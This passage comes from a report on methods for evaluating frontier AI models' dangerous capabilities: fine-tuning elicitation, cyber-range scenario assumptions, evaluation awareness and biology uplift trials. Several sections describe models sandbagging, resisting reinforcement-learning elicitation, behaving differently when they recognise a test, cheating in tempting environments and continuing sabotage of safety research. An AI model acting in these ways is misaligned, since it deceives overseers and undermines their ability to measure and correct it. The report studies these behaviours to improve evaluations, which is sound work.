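In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. Training on a stronger model's solutions, choosing the best of several possible actions, and similar additions improved performance by at most four points. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.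 All the models scored zero on the cyber ranges unless they received hints, so the ranges were too hard to show whether training had helped.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. That finding contributed to the decision to release the weights. Part of the reasoning was that a model scoring below o3 should also be below High, so any mistake in o3's rating would carry over to the fine-tuned model's rating.

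The study was also meant to estimate how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could do with those. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, which is a safer error than understating it. But their training data were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used basic scaffolds and did not try restoring the dangerous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker without these limitations might have got further.

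The models are now old, but few developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone this kind of fine-tuning test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such tests should be a necessary step, because prompting the released version gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

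Fine-tuning can also provide information about models that attackers can only prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tried 11 attacks on models protected by eight methods for removing knowledge, and on nine models with safety training. The success of some attacks that changed a model's weights or internal activity correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Developers can therefore use fine-tuning tests for early warning of weaknesses that no known prompt exposes.

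### What a null result supports

Sometimes the model's score barely changes after fine-tuning. Suppose the testers train it on the practice networks with demonstrations better than its own work, and it still reaches only six of the twenty test networks. This is good evidence that it cannot reach many more with that scaffold and budget, and that an attacker with similar training data could not quickly raise that number much.

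If fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's score, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability when the same training has restored the score of a password-locked copy. If the locked copy's score stays low, the null result on the original is very weak evidence. One or two successes give only modest reassurance. In the final auditing game, training on the right task worked on both sandbaggers, but a method that fails on half of such models would still work on both a quarter of the time.

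A null result also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its algorithm, its length and the size of each adjustment, so one failed run may reflect a poor choice of settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing knowledge from a model resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A test that ended after 200 steps could miss an ability that would return after 1,000. According to the same document, it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

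If a model fails to show an ability after reinforcement learning alone, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than if it fails after training on demonstrations. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be made to resist reinforcement-learning elicitation, although supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability. Testers who can obtain good demonstrations should use both methods.

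In a test for sandbagging, a null result from fine-tuning can be much more informative than a gain. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 models are sandbagging, and training substantially improves 95% of the sandbaggers and 20% of the benign models. Then 95 sandbaggers and 380 benign models improve, so a model that improves has only a 20% chance of being a sandbagger. Of the 1,525 models that do not improve, five are sandbaggers, or about 0.3%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If models learned to resist the training, the 95% would fall, and a null result would be much weaker evidence against sandbagging.

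### Signs that a model is sandbagging

A developer may be able to argue from other evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer suggests three kinds: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. The first is no longer a safe assumption. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system and behave differently during evaluations, which also affects the design of test scenarios.

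The other two are still worth checking. A model that sandbags on a few tasks risks an odd pattern of scores, and one that sandbags on many gives developers more chances to notice the habit and train it away. But trends in dangerous abilities are often irregular, and nobody knows what to expect for a new skill. Cedar avoided an odd pattern because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model. This shows that a sandbagger can produce a normal-looking pattern, but not how likely a model would be to do so without such training.

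Scores below chance would be stronger evidence of sandbagging. Random guessing gets about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, so a model that got only 10 would almost certainly be recognising correct answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested it on small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near 25 therefore does not rule out sandbagging, and a capable model could presumably aim for that score.

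Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging is unreliable, at least with older open-weight models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models and models known to sandbag 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on six.

A model's written reasoning can be more useful. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models that wrote about underperforming and then gave wrong answers. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning from a normal run, the models nearly always answered correctly, so the original reasoning had contributed to the failure. These models were responding to text that researchers had optimised to make them underperform. Cedar and Oak left no such explanation because they had been trained directly to behave this way.

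Anthropic checks its own tests for this kind of evidence. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a review of 1,000 transcripts. Of these, 403 came from the final model on subjects other than biology, and 597 came from a helpful-only version on biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy.

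If a sandbagging model mentioned its intention in just 0.3% of transcripts, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one mention about 95% of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), though the grader would still have to notice it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the card for an earlier model, describes Anthropic as believing that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. The commentary expresses doubt that developers can count on this remaining true. If a model never mentions sandbagging, a larger sample will not produce an admission.

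## Designing the scenario and listing what it takes for granted

Fine-tuning, scaffolds and larger budgets change how well a model does a task, while the scenario determines how much of the real task it has to do. A scenario assumption is any resource a test provides, or obstacle it removes, that someone making a real attempt would have to obtain or overcome. The employee password in the earlier example is one, and so is the absence of anyone watching the network. Testers have to make assumptions because they cannot let a model attack real companies. But if they do not write those assumptions down, readers will probably credit the model with steps it never took.

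### How to audit a scenario

1. Describe a real attempt from start to finish, as the actor in question would carry it out. The criminal group has to pick a company, get into its network, find the valuable file and copy it out before anyone stops them.
2. Note who performs each step in the test. Any step that the testers perform, or that nobody performs, is something the scenario grants.
3. List what the actor would have that the model lacks.
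4. Check the list against the finished environment and the transcripts, because testers sometimes grant things by accident.
5. Remove or restore one item at a time, with the same model version, scaffold, budget and networks, and run the test again.
6. Report every score together with the conditions that produced it.

| Assumption | Effect on the test | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows of a weakness | It does not have to search for one | The actor could read about the weakness in a public notice |
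| The model has access | It does not have to break in | The actor works at the company or can buy a password |
| Someone states the goal | It does not have to form an intention | A person is directing the model |
| Nobody defends the network | Mistakes cost nothing | The actor picks companies that nobody monitors |
| No internet | It cannot look anything up | Rarely, for an ordinary criminal |
| Little time | Long attacks fail | The actor has a deadline |
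| No human helper | It must recover from errors alone | The threat is a model acting by itself |

The first four rows tend to raise the score and the last three to lower it. Restoring something the test withheld can also cause problems. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on a commercial range with 27 flags (hidden markers that prove a break-in). The agents appeared to capture 19, but only 14 counted because they had looked up published solutions. Internet access let them search for answers, so part of the test no longer measured hacking. Connecting an attacking model to real systems is also hazardous.

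Cyber benchmarks differ a great deal in how much they give away about the flaw. OpenAI describes five of them in its GPT-5.6 system card:

| Benchmark | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym | A description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it |
| ExploitBench | A short description of the flaw, the code and the patch that fixed it |
| SEC-bench Pro | The code, the relevant file paths and the broad type of flaw |
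| VulnLMP | The code of widely used software, in which the model must choose where to look |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI ran it | A general description of the task, without the code |

ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw, so a high score is evidence that the model can turn a flaw into an attack, not that it could have found the flaw itself. CVE-Bench has one version that describes the flaw to the model and one that doesn't, and OpenAI ran only the second. Running both would have measured how much the description affects the model's score on the same targets.

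### A worked example

In this invented example, the testers run the model five times on each of the twenty practice networks. In the original scenario, they give it an employee's password, name an unrepaired flaw in the company's software, and leave the network undefended. The model reaches the file in 80% of runs. The testers then stop naming the flaw, withhold the password, and add defenders, in that order.

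| What the scenario still grants | Success | Threat to which the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| Named flaw, password, no defenders | 80% | A disloyal employee who knows of the flaw, at a company that nobody monitors |
| Password, no defenders | 60% | Criminals with a stolen password, at a company that nobody monitors |
| No defenders | 25% | Criminals starting from outside, at a company that nobody monitors |
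| None of the three | 10% | Criminals starting from outside, at a company with a working security team |

None of these figures is the model's "true" ability. For the criminal group, 25% is a better guide than the 10% from the hardest test, because criminals are more likely to look for companies that nobody monitors than for well-defended ones. If stolen passwords are easy to buy, 60% is a better guide. A developer that reported only the 80% would overstate what outsiders can do.

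The order in which testers remove the assumptions also matters. Suppose they make each change alone, starting from the original scenario. Success falls by 20 points to 60% without the named flaw, by 35 points to 45% without the password, and by 30 points to 50% with defenders. These drops add up to 85 points, but making all three changes together lowers success by only 70. The effects overlap because a run that fails for lack of a password cannot also fail because of the defenders. Adding defenders lowers success by 30 points if testers do it first but by only 15 if they do it last, so "defenders account for 15 points" is meaningless without the order.

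Testing every combination of three grants takes eight conditions. At $16 a run, the figure used earlier for the largest budget, 100 runs of each condition would cost $12,800. Ten grants have 1,024 combinations, too many to test. A cheaper plan is to remove each grant on its own from the full scenario and add each on its own to the bare one. For ten grants, this takes 22 conditions, including the full and bare scenarios themselves. Adding grants to the bare scenario shows what an attacker would gain by acquiring one more thing. If a password alone raises success from 10% to 35%, while the named flaw alone raises it to 20%, stolen passwords deserve more attention than public notices about flaws.

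Small samples make these comparisons less reliable. With 100 independent runs per condition, the difference between 25% and 10% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is probably real. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error is about 12 points, and the testers could not tell whether the difference was real.

Sometimes the bare scenario is so hard that every model scores zero, as happened when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on its cyber ranges without hints. Removing anything more is then pointless, but the testers can restore things they had granted the model until the score rises, which at least shows which step was stopping it.

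### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Two of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, were built within about a year of each other but differ on several of the assumptions in the list. AISI described the assumptions of The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Zero Energy is newer and simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

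| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the target | AISI planted one | AISI planted none |
| Starting position | Access to the company's network | Network access, but no account on the company's systems |
| Protections | Weak, with no defensive tools | Separate administrator workstation, protected internal traffic, antivirus-style software on machines |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
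| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished 7 of 10 attempts | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Solved all 11 runs that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Solved all 12 runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from seven in ten to none resembles the worked example, but AISI changed the route and the protections together, so the results don't show which change stopped the model. A third range, Doing Life, helps a little in separating the two. It has antivirus software on every machine and older protocols switched off, though AISI considers it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. Constantin says AISI's ranges before Zero Energy had a weak path built in. Hardening may therefore be enough to stop this model near the end even when a route exists.

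The newer models' results are much clearer. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true success rate were below about 78%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could break into a more secure network without human help, by routes that AISI had not planted. The testers gave the models only a goal. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Removing the planted route therefore made the test harder and also let AISI observe an ability that would have been difficult to see on a range with a prepared solution.

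AISI also published a long list of what Zero Energy took for granted. Several items made the range easier than a well-run real network:

- No security team or AI responder was working against the model.
- AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow: control of the research part of the network.
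- A mistake in the router's settings let the model reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines facing the outside.

The fourth step of an audit should catch accidents like the router mistake, which gave the models part of the access that AISI had meant them to earn. Only a rerun with the correct settings could show how much this helped them.

Other items probably made the range harder to attack than many real companies. It was small and tidy, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. AISI says better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It also notes that a network without cloud services is unusual today, which could raise or lower the score. So the score measures ability under conditions that AISI has described unusually well, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on success against a typical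 company.

The absence of responders may matter most, because the attacks took so long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. A security team would have had nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores give some reason to think that skill at breaking in improved while skill at avoiding detection did not.

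AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability. One way for a model to meet the threshold is to carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be right if "fully hardened" means more protection than Zero Energy had. Because "hardened" is undefined, whoever chooses the test range also largely decides whether the model meets the threshold.

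### What active defenders change

In an April 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put defenders into ranges and compared the results on the same networks with and without them. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker and received no map of the network. The defenders were AI agents that knew the whole network, held administrator passwords and could block traffic, stop programs or change credentials. The table gives the flags the attacker captured in one-hour sessions on two simulated networks.

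| Defence | Six machines | Thirty machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine barely helped the larger network, because the attacker could use similar machines beside it, but defending every machine stopped the attack. On two more realistic ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, a defender cut the number of captured machines from all 16 to none in a military intelligence scenario and by 45% in an enterprise scenario, where it also made the attacker about three times slower.

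These zeros depend on assumptions about the defender. On the thirty-machine network, the defenders with full coverage blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The researchers scored flags and captured machines, so the defenders were not penalised for taking the company offline. A real security team has to keep the business running and could not copy that defence for long. On the two realistic ranges, the defenders also had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack began. Real defenders know their networks, but they rarely get to repair everything just before an intruder arrives. Most of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES or Alias Robotics, a security company, and both have a commercial interest in such ranges and agents.

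Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will remain useful as models advance, because defenders will improve along with attackers. That keeps the test from becoming too easy, but if attackers and defenders both become much stronger, the score may stay at 30% while the danger to companies without AI defenders grows. A developer that wants to compare models over time should test them against one fixed defender as well as the latest one.

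### Whether small models match Mythos Preview

A 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was largely about an assumption that a test scenario can make, that the model already knows where to look. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics accused the company of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Others claimed that even small models could match Mythos Preview at finding software flaws if shown the relevant code.

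Showing a model the relevant code spares it from searching for that code, which is most of the work in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a dangerous flaw. A small model and a large model both recognise the flawed function 90% of the time, but the small model also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions and the large one on 0.05%. If the testers show each model only the flawed function, both score 90% and appear equally capable. If the models read the whole program, the small one raises about 500 false alarms and the large one about five. An alarm from the small model has roughly a 0.2% chance of being real, while one from the large model has about a 15% chance.

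Testers can detect this problem by including code without the flaw, ideally a repaired version of the same function. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it understands the code.

The sceptics still have a serious argument, because an attacker may be able to automate the search cheaply. Simple software could feed every function to the small model and test each alarm. If a test costs $1, checking 500 alarms costs $500, which the criminal group could easily afford, but if each alarm takes an expert a day, checking all 500 takes about two years of working days. Whether small models pose the same threat therefore depends on how much money and expert time checking takes, which a test on preselected code does not measure. Someone also still has to turn the flaw into a working attack.

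In the defender study, a small model also matched a large one when the scenario supplied more. As an attacker without a map or passwords, the small model alias2-mini captured none of 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. As a defender with full knowledge of the network and control of its machines, alias2-mini prevented essentially as many captures as Opus on the two simulated networks above. It did worse on the enterprise range, where it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Defence is a different skill from finding flaws, but these results suggest that equal scores on an easy version of a task don't establish equal ability on the full one. To settle the dispute about Mythos Preview, testers would have to run both models with the relevant code picked out and again with the whole program, then compare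 the cost per confirmed flaw.

### Tests of ability and tests of tendency

Telling the model its goal doesn't invalidate most tests of ability. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack, as a criminal would. But that instruction would invalidate a test of whether a model tends to attack unasked, because the model would have been asked. Such a test needs an ordinary task, an opportunity to misbehave and an acceptable way to finish without misbehaving.

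AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research show how much a scenario's starting point matters. When AISI gave the model research tasks, it found no confirmed sabotage. When it placed the model in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued in about 1% of runs. That figure estimates how often the model continues misbehaviour that the testers have started, not how often it starts by itself.

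In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), AISI researchers made a broader criticism. They compared research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test. Scenarios that steer a model toward a particular behaviour make the same mistakes more likely. If testers tell a model to achieve a goal by any means, and set up the scenario so that only deception will work, a model that deceives may be doing little more than following instructions.

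A leading scenario can still be reasonably defended as evidence that a behaviour can occur. Users also give forceful instructions, and a developer needs to know whether a model will deceive people under pressure. Rare behaviour may also never appear in a few hundred neutral runs, so testers have to create conditions that make it more likely. But these reasons don't justify using the rate in that scenario to estimate the rate in everyday use, or attributing the behaviour to a hidden motive.

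Adding a control answers the criticism better. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's March 2026 study of its o3 model, used two versions of a question-and-answer test. In the first, the model learned that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment. In the second, scoring below that level would. During training, reasoning about being in an evaluation increased significantly only in the version that rewarded a low score. Because the two versions were otherwise nearly identical, this difference is much better evidence about incentives than a striking transcript from one of them.

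### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or its belief about what the test is for. It works like an unintended assumption in the scenario, because a practice network with no employees and an oddly convenient file may look like a test. The recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

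Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean the newer model recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often. Apollo also found that in one of its sandbagging tests, the model was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

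A model's wrong idea of what an evaluation is for may matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

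Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when the models were given the correct objective and fell substantially when they were given an incorrect one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary on the experiment, reports a swing of 74 percentage points for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

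An informal experiment on Anthropic's models seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But besides announcing a test, the added sentence revealed that the test concerned behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. The result covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

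Anthropic uses the model's internal activity as well as its words to measure whether it recognizes a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its reviewers found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the safety results for that change.

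These experiments all concern safety behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's study of o3 suggests that ordinary capability tests may be less affected. Over the part of training it examined, the share of samples in which the model identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on capability evaluations. More general reasoning about how a task would be graded increased on both. However, the capability evaluations were hard engineering tasks, and a request to break into a network looks far more like a safety test. A model might hold back because it takes such a request as a test of whether it will refuse.

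Testers can add the model's belief about the test to the audit. On the practice networks, they could compare runs in which the model is told nothing about the test, that it is a test, the correct objective (reaching the file by any route inside the range), and a wrong objective (showing restraint). If the correct objective raises success from 25% to 40%, the model had probably been misreading the task, and 40% is the better estimate of what it can do for a criminal who states his goal plainly.

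Telling the model the objective would defeat the purpose of a test of tendency, so testers have to make the scenario more realistic. OpenAI does this by having the new model continue real conversations and coding sessions. The model very rarely reasoned about graders or monitors in these simulations. To check the coding sessions, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The method works for situations that already occur in ordinary use, but few ordinary users try to break into a hardened network, so testers still have to invent scenarios for the most dangerous tasks.

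## Measuring how much a model helps people, with controlled trials

On a cyber range the model does the work itself, so testers can watch it succeed or fail. In biology a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand, so testing the model alone doesn't show how well that person would do with its help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving the model to some people but not others and comparing the results. The method also works for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial by RAND. The developer in the running example could have one group of novices attack the practice networks with the model and another group without it.

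### Why expert questions are a poor guide

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a SecureBio virology test on which experts average 22%. Epoch AI found that models had approached the maximum score on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the questions are no longer informative, but they found recent gains on hard questions that may matter for real-world risk.

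Such scores measure what the model knows, but a novice may not benefit from that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The experts who write the questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant details, so the tests assume a user who can do the same. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the physical work, perhaps over several days.

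In a large planning trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, experts rated the instruction a model gave to non-experts who were planning attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Between 19% and 69% of the rated samples reached expert level, depending on the type of weapon. But the model improved people's plans enough to meet the study's standard for only one of the four types.

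### How a trial works

The trial by Hong and colleagues, who mostly work at the research nonprofit Active Site, is the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with access to models and 76 to the comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

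The comparison group could use search engines, YouTube and other ordinary websites, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other group had all of that plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Anthropic argues for comparing a model with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to reach. That argument is weaker now that anyone can download a capable model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes comparing Beam with another model, Kimi K3, to estimate what releasing Beam would add. Such comparisons can hide a gradual rise. If each of five releases gives 1.3 times the success of the one before, every step looks small, but together they multiply success by 3.7. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

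Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results, or they can pick whichever measure looks best. Hong and colleagues registered theirs in advance as completion of three core tasks that stand in for the main stages of rebuilding a virus. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. Blinding is less secure in a planning trial because a grader may recognise a model's prose.

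The main analysis should count everyone assigned to each group, including those who quit, because the people who stay may differ between groups. For the task of growing cells, this choice affected whether the result was statistically significant. Among all 153 participants, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, which was a significant difference.

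### Differences and ratios

If a share p₀ of people succeed without the model and p₁ succeed with it, uplift can mean the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. The same threefold ratio can describe very different changes:

| Success without the model | With it | Ratio | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points | About 7,800 |
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | About 770 |
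| 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 points | About 60 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 60 points | About 10 |

The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. In the first row, the model adds two successes per 1,000 people who try. That could matter a great deal if each success might kill thousands, but a trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it.

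Published ratios also need careful reading because some compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answering biology questions on a computer were 4.16 times more accurate with models, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

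### What planning trials have found

By July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported a trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

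The comparison group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4 therefore raised the average by 38 points over the comparison group, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5, or a difference of 80 points, would add significant risk. It decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out danger, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

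This caution was reasonable because the result was very imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on each average. If those margins describe the error in the averages, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The upper threshold also could not have been met, because the comparison group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 75 points.

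The scores are also marks for a plan, not chances of success, and every participant made at least one critical error. The ratio of the average scores depends on the mark scheme. If the scheme had 100 points and the graders added 50 more for easy steps that everyone gets right, the averages would become 50% and 75%, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 with no change in anybody's plan.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with a harder task and more expert participants. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, significantly better than the six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a protocol free of them. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, compared with 5.6 for ten people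 using the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over an extra day. These groups are probably too small to rank similar models. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, so the biologists seem to have added little.

In a second trial, ten biologists with the same model drafted plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged how much the model had contributed. The graders found no plan that was both heavily assisted by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no comparison group, so their judgement is an expert opinion about uplift, not a measurement. By June, Anthropic had concluded that the newer Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

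Gupta and colleagues had far more participants, 527 in all, spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned with a search engine, some planned with an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and later revised it with the model. Each plan's score combined four to six expert ratings, and the experts did not know who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at that kind of request, and in a retest the model no longer produced a material improvement.

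A rule this strict rarely produces false positives, but it can miss real uplift. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count because new plans showed no matching gain. "No material uplift" in the other three scenarios therefore means that the study did not demonstrate uplift, not that it showed there was none.

The Beam trial, reported in November 2026, is more recent but much smaller. Reflection treated it as one input to its assessment, and acknowledges that the trial covered a single pathogen and that the result was not statistically significant.

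### What happened in the laboratory

Participants in the Hong and colleagues trial worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, without instructions or help from staff. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share who completed each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
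| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

On the main outcome, four people succeeded with models and five without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). In absolute terms, the interval runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have done better than the group without models.

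Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from about 7% to 12%. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this count overstates the evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

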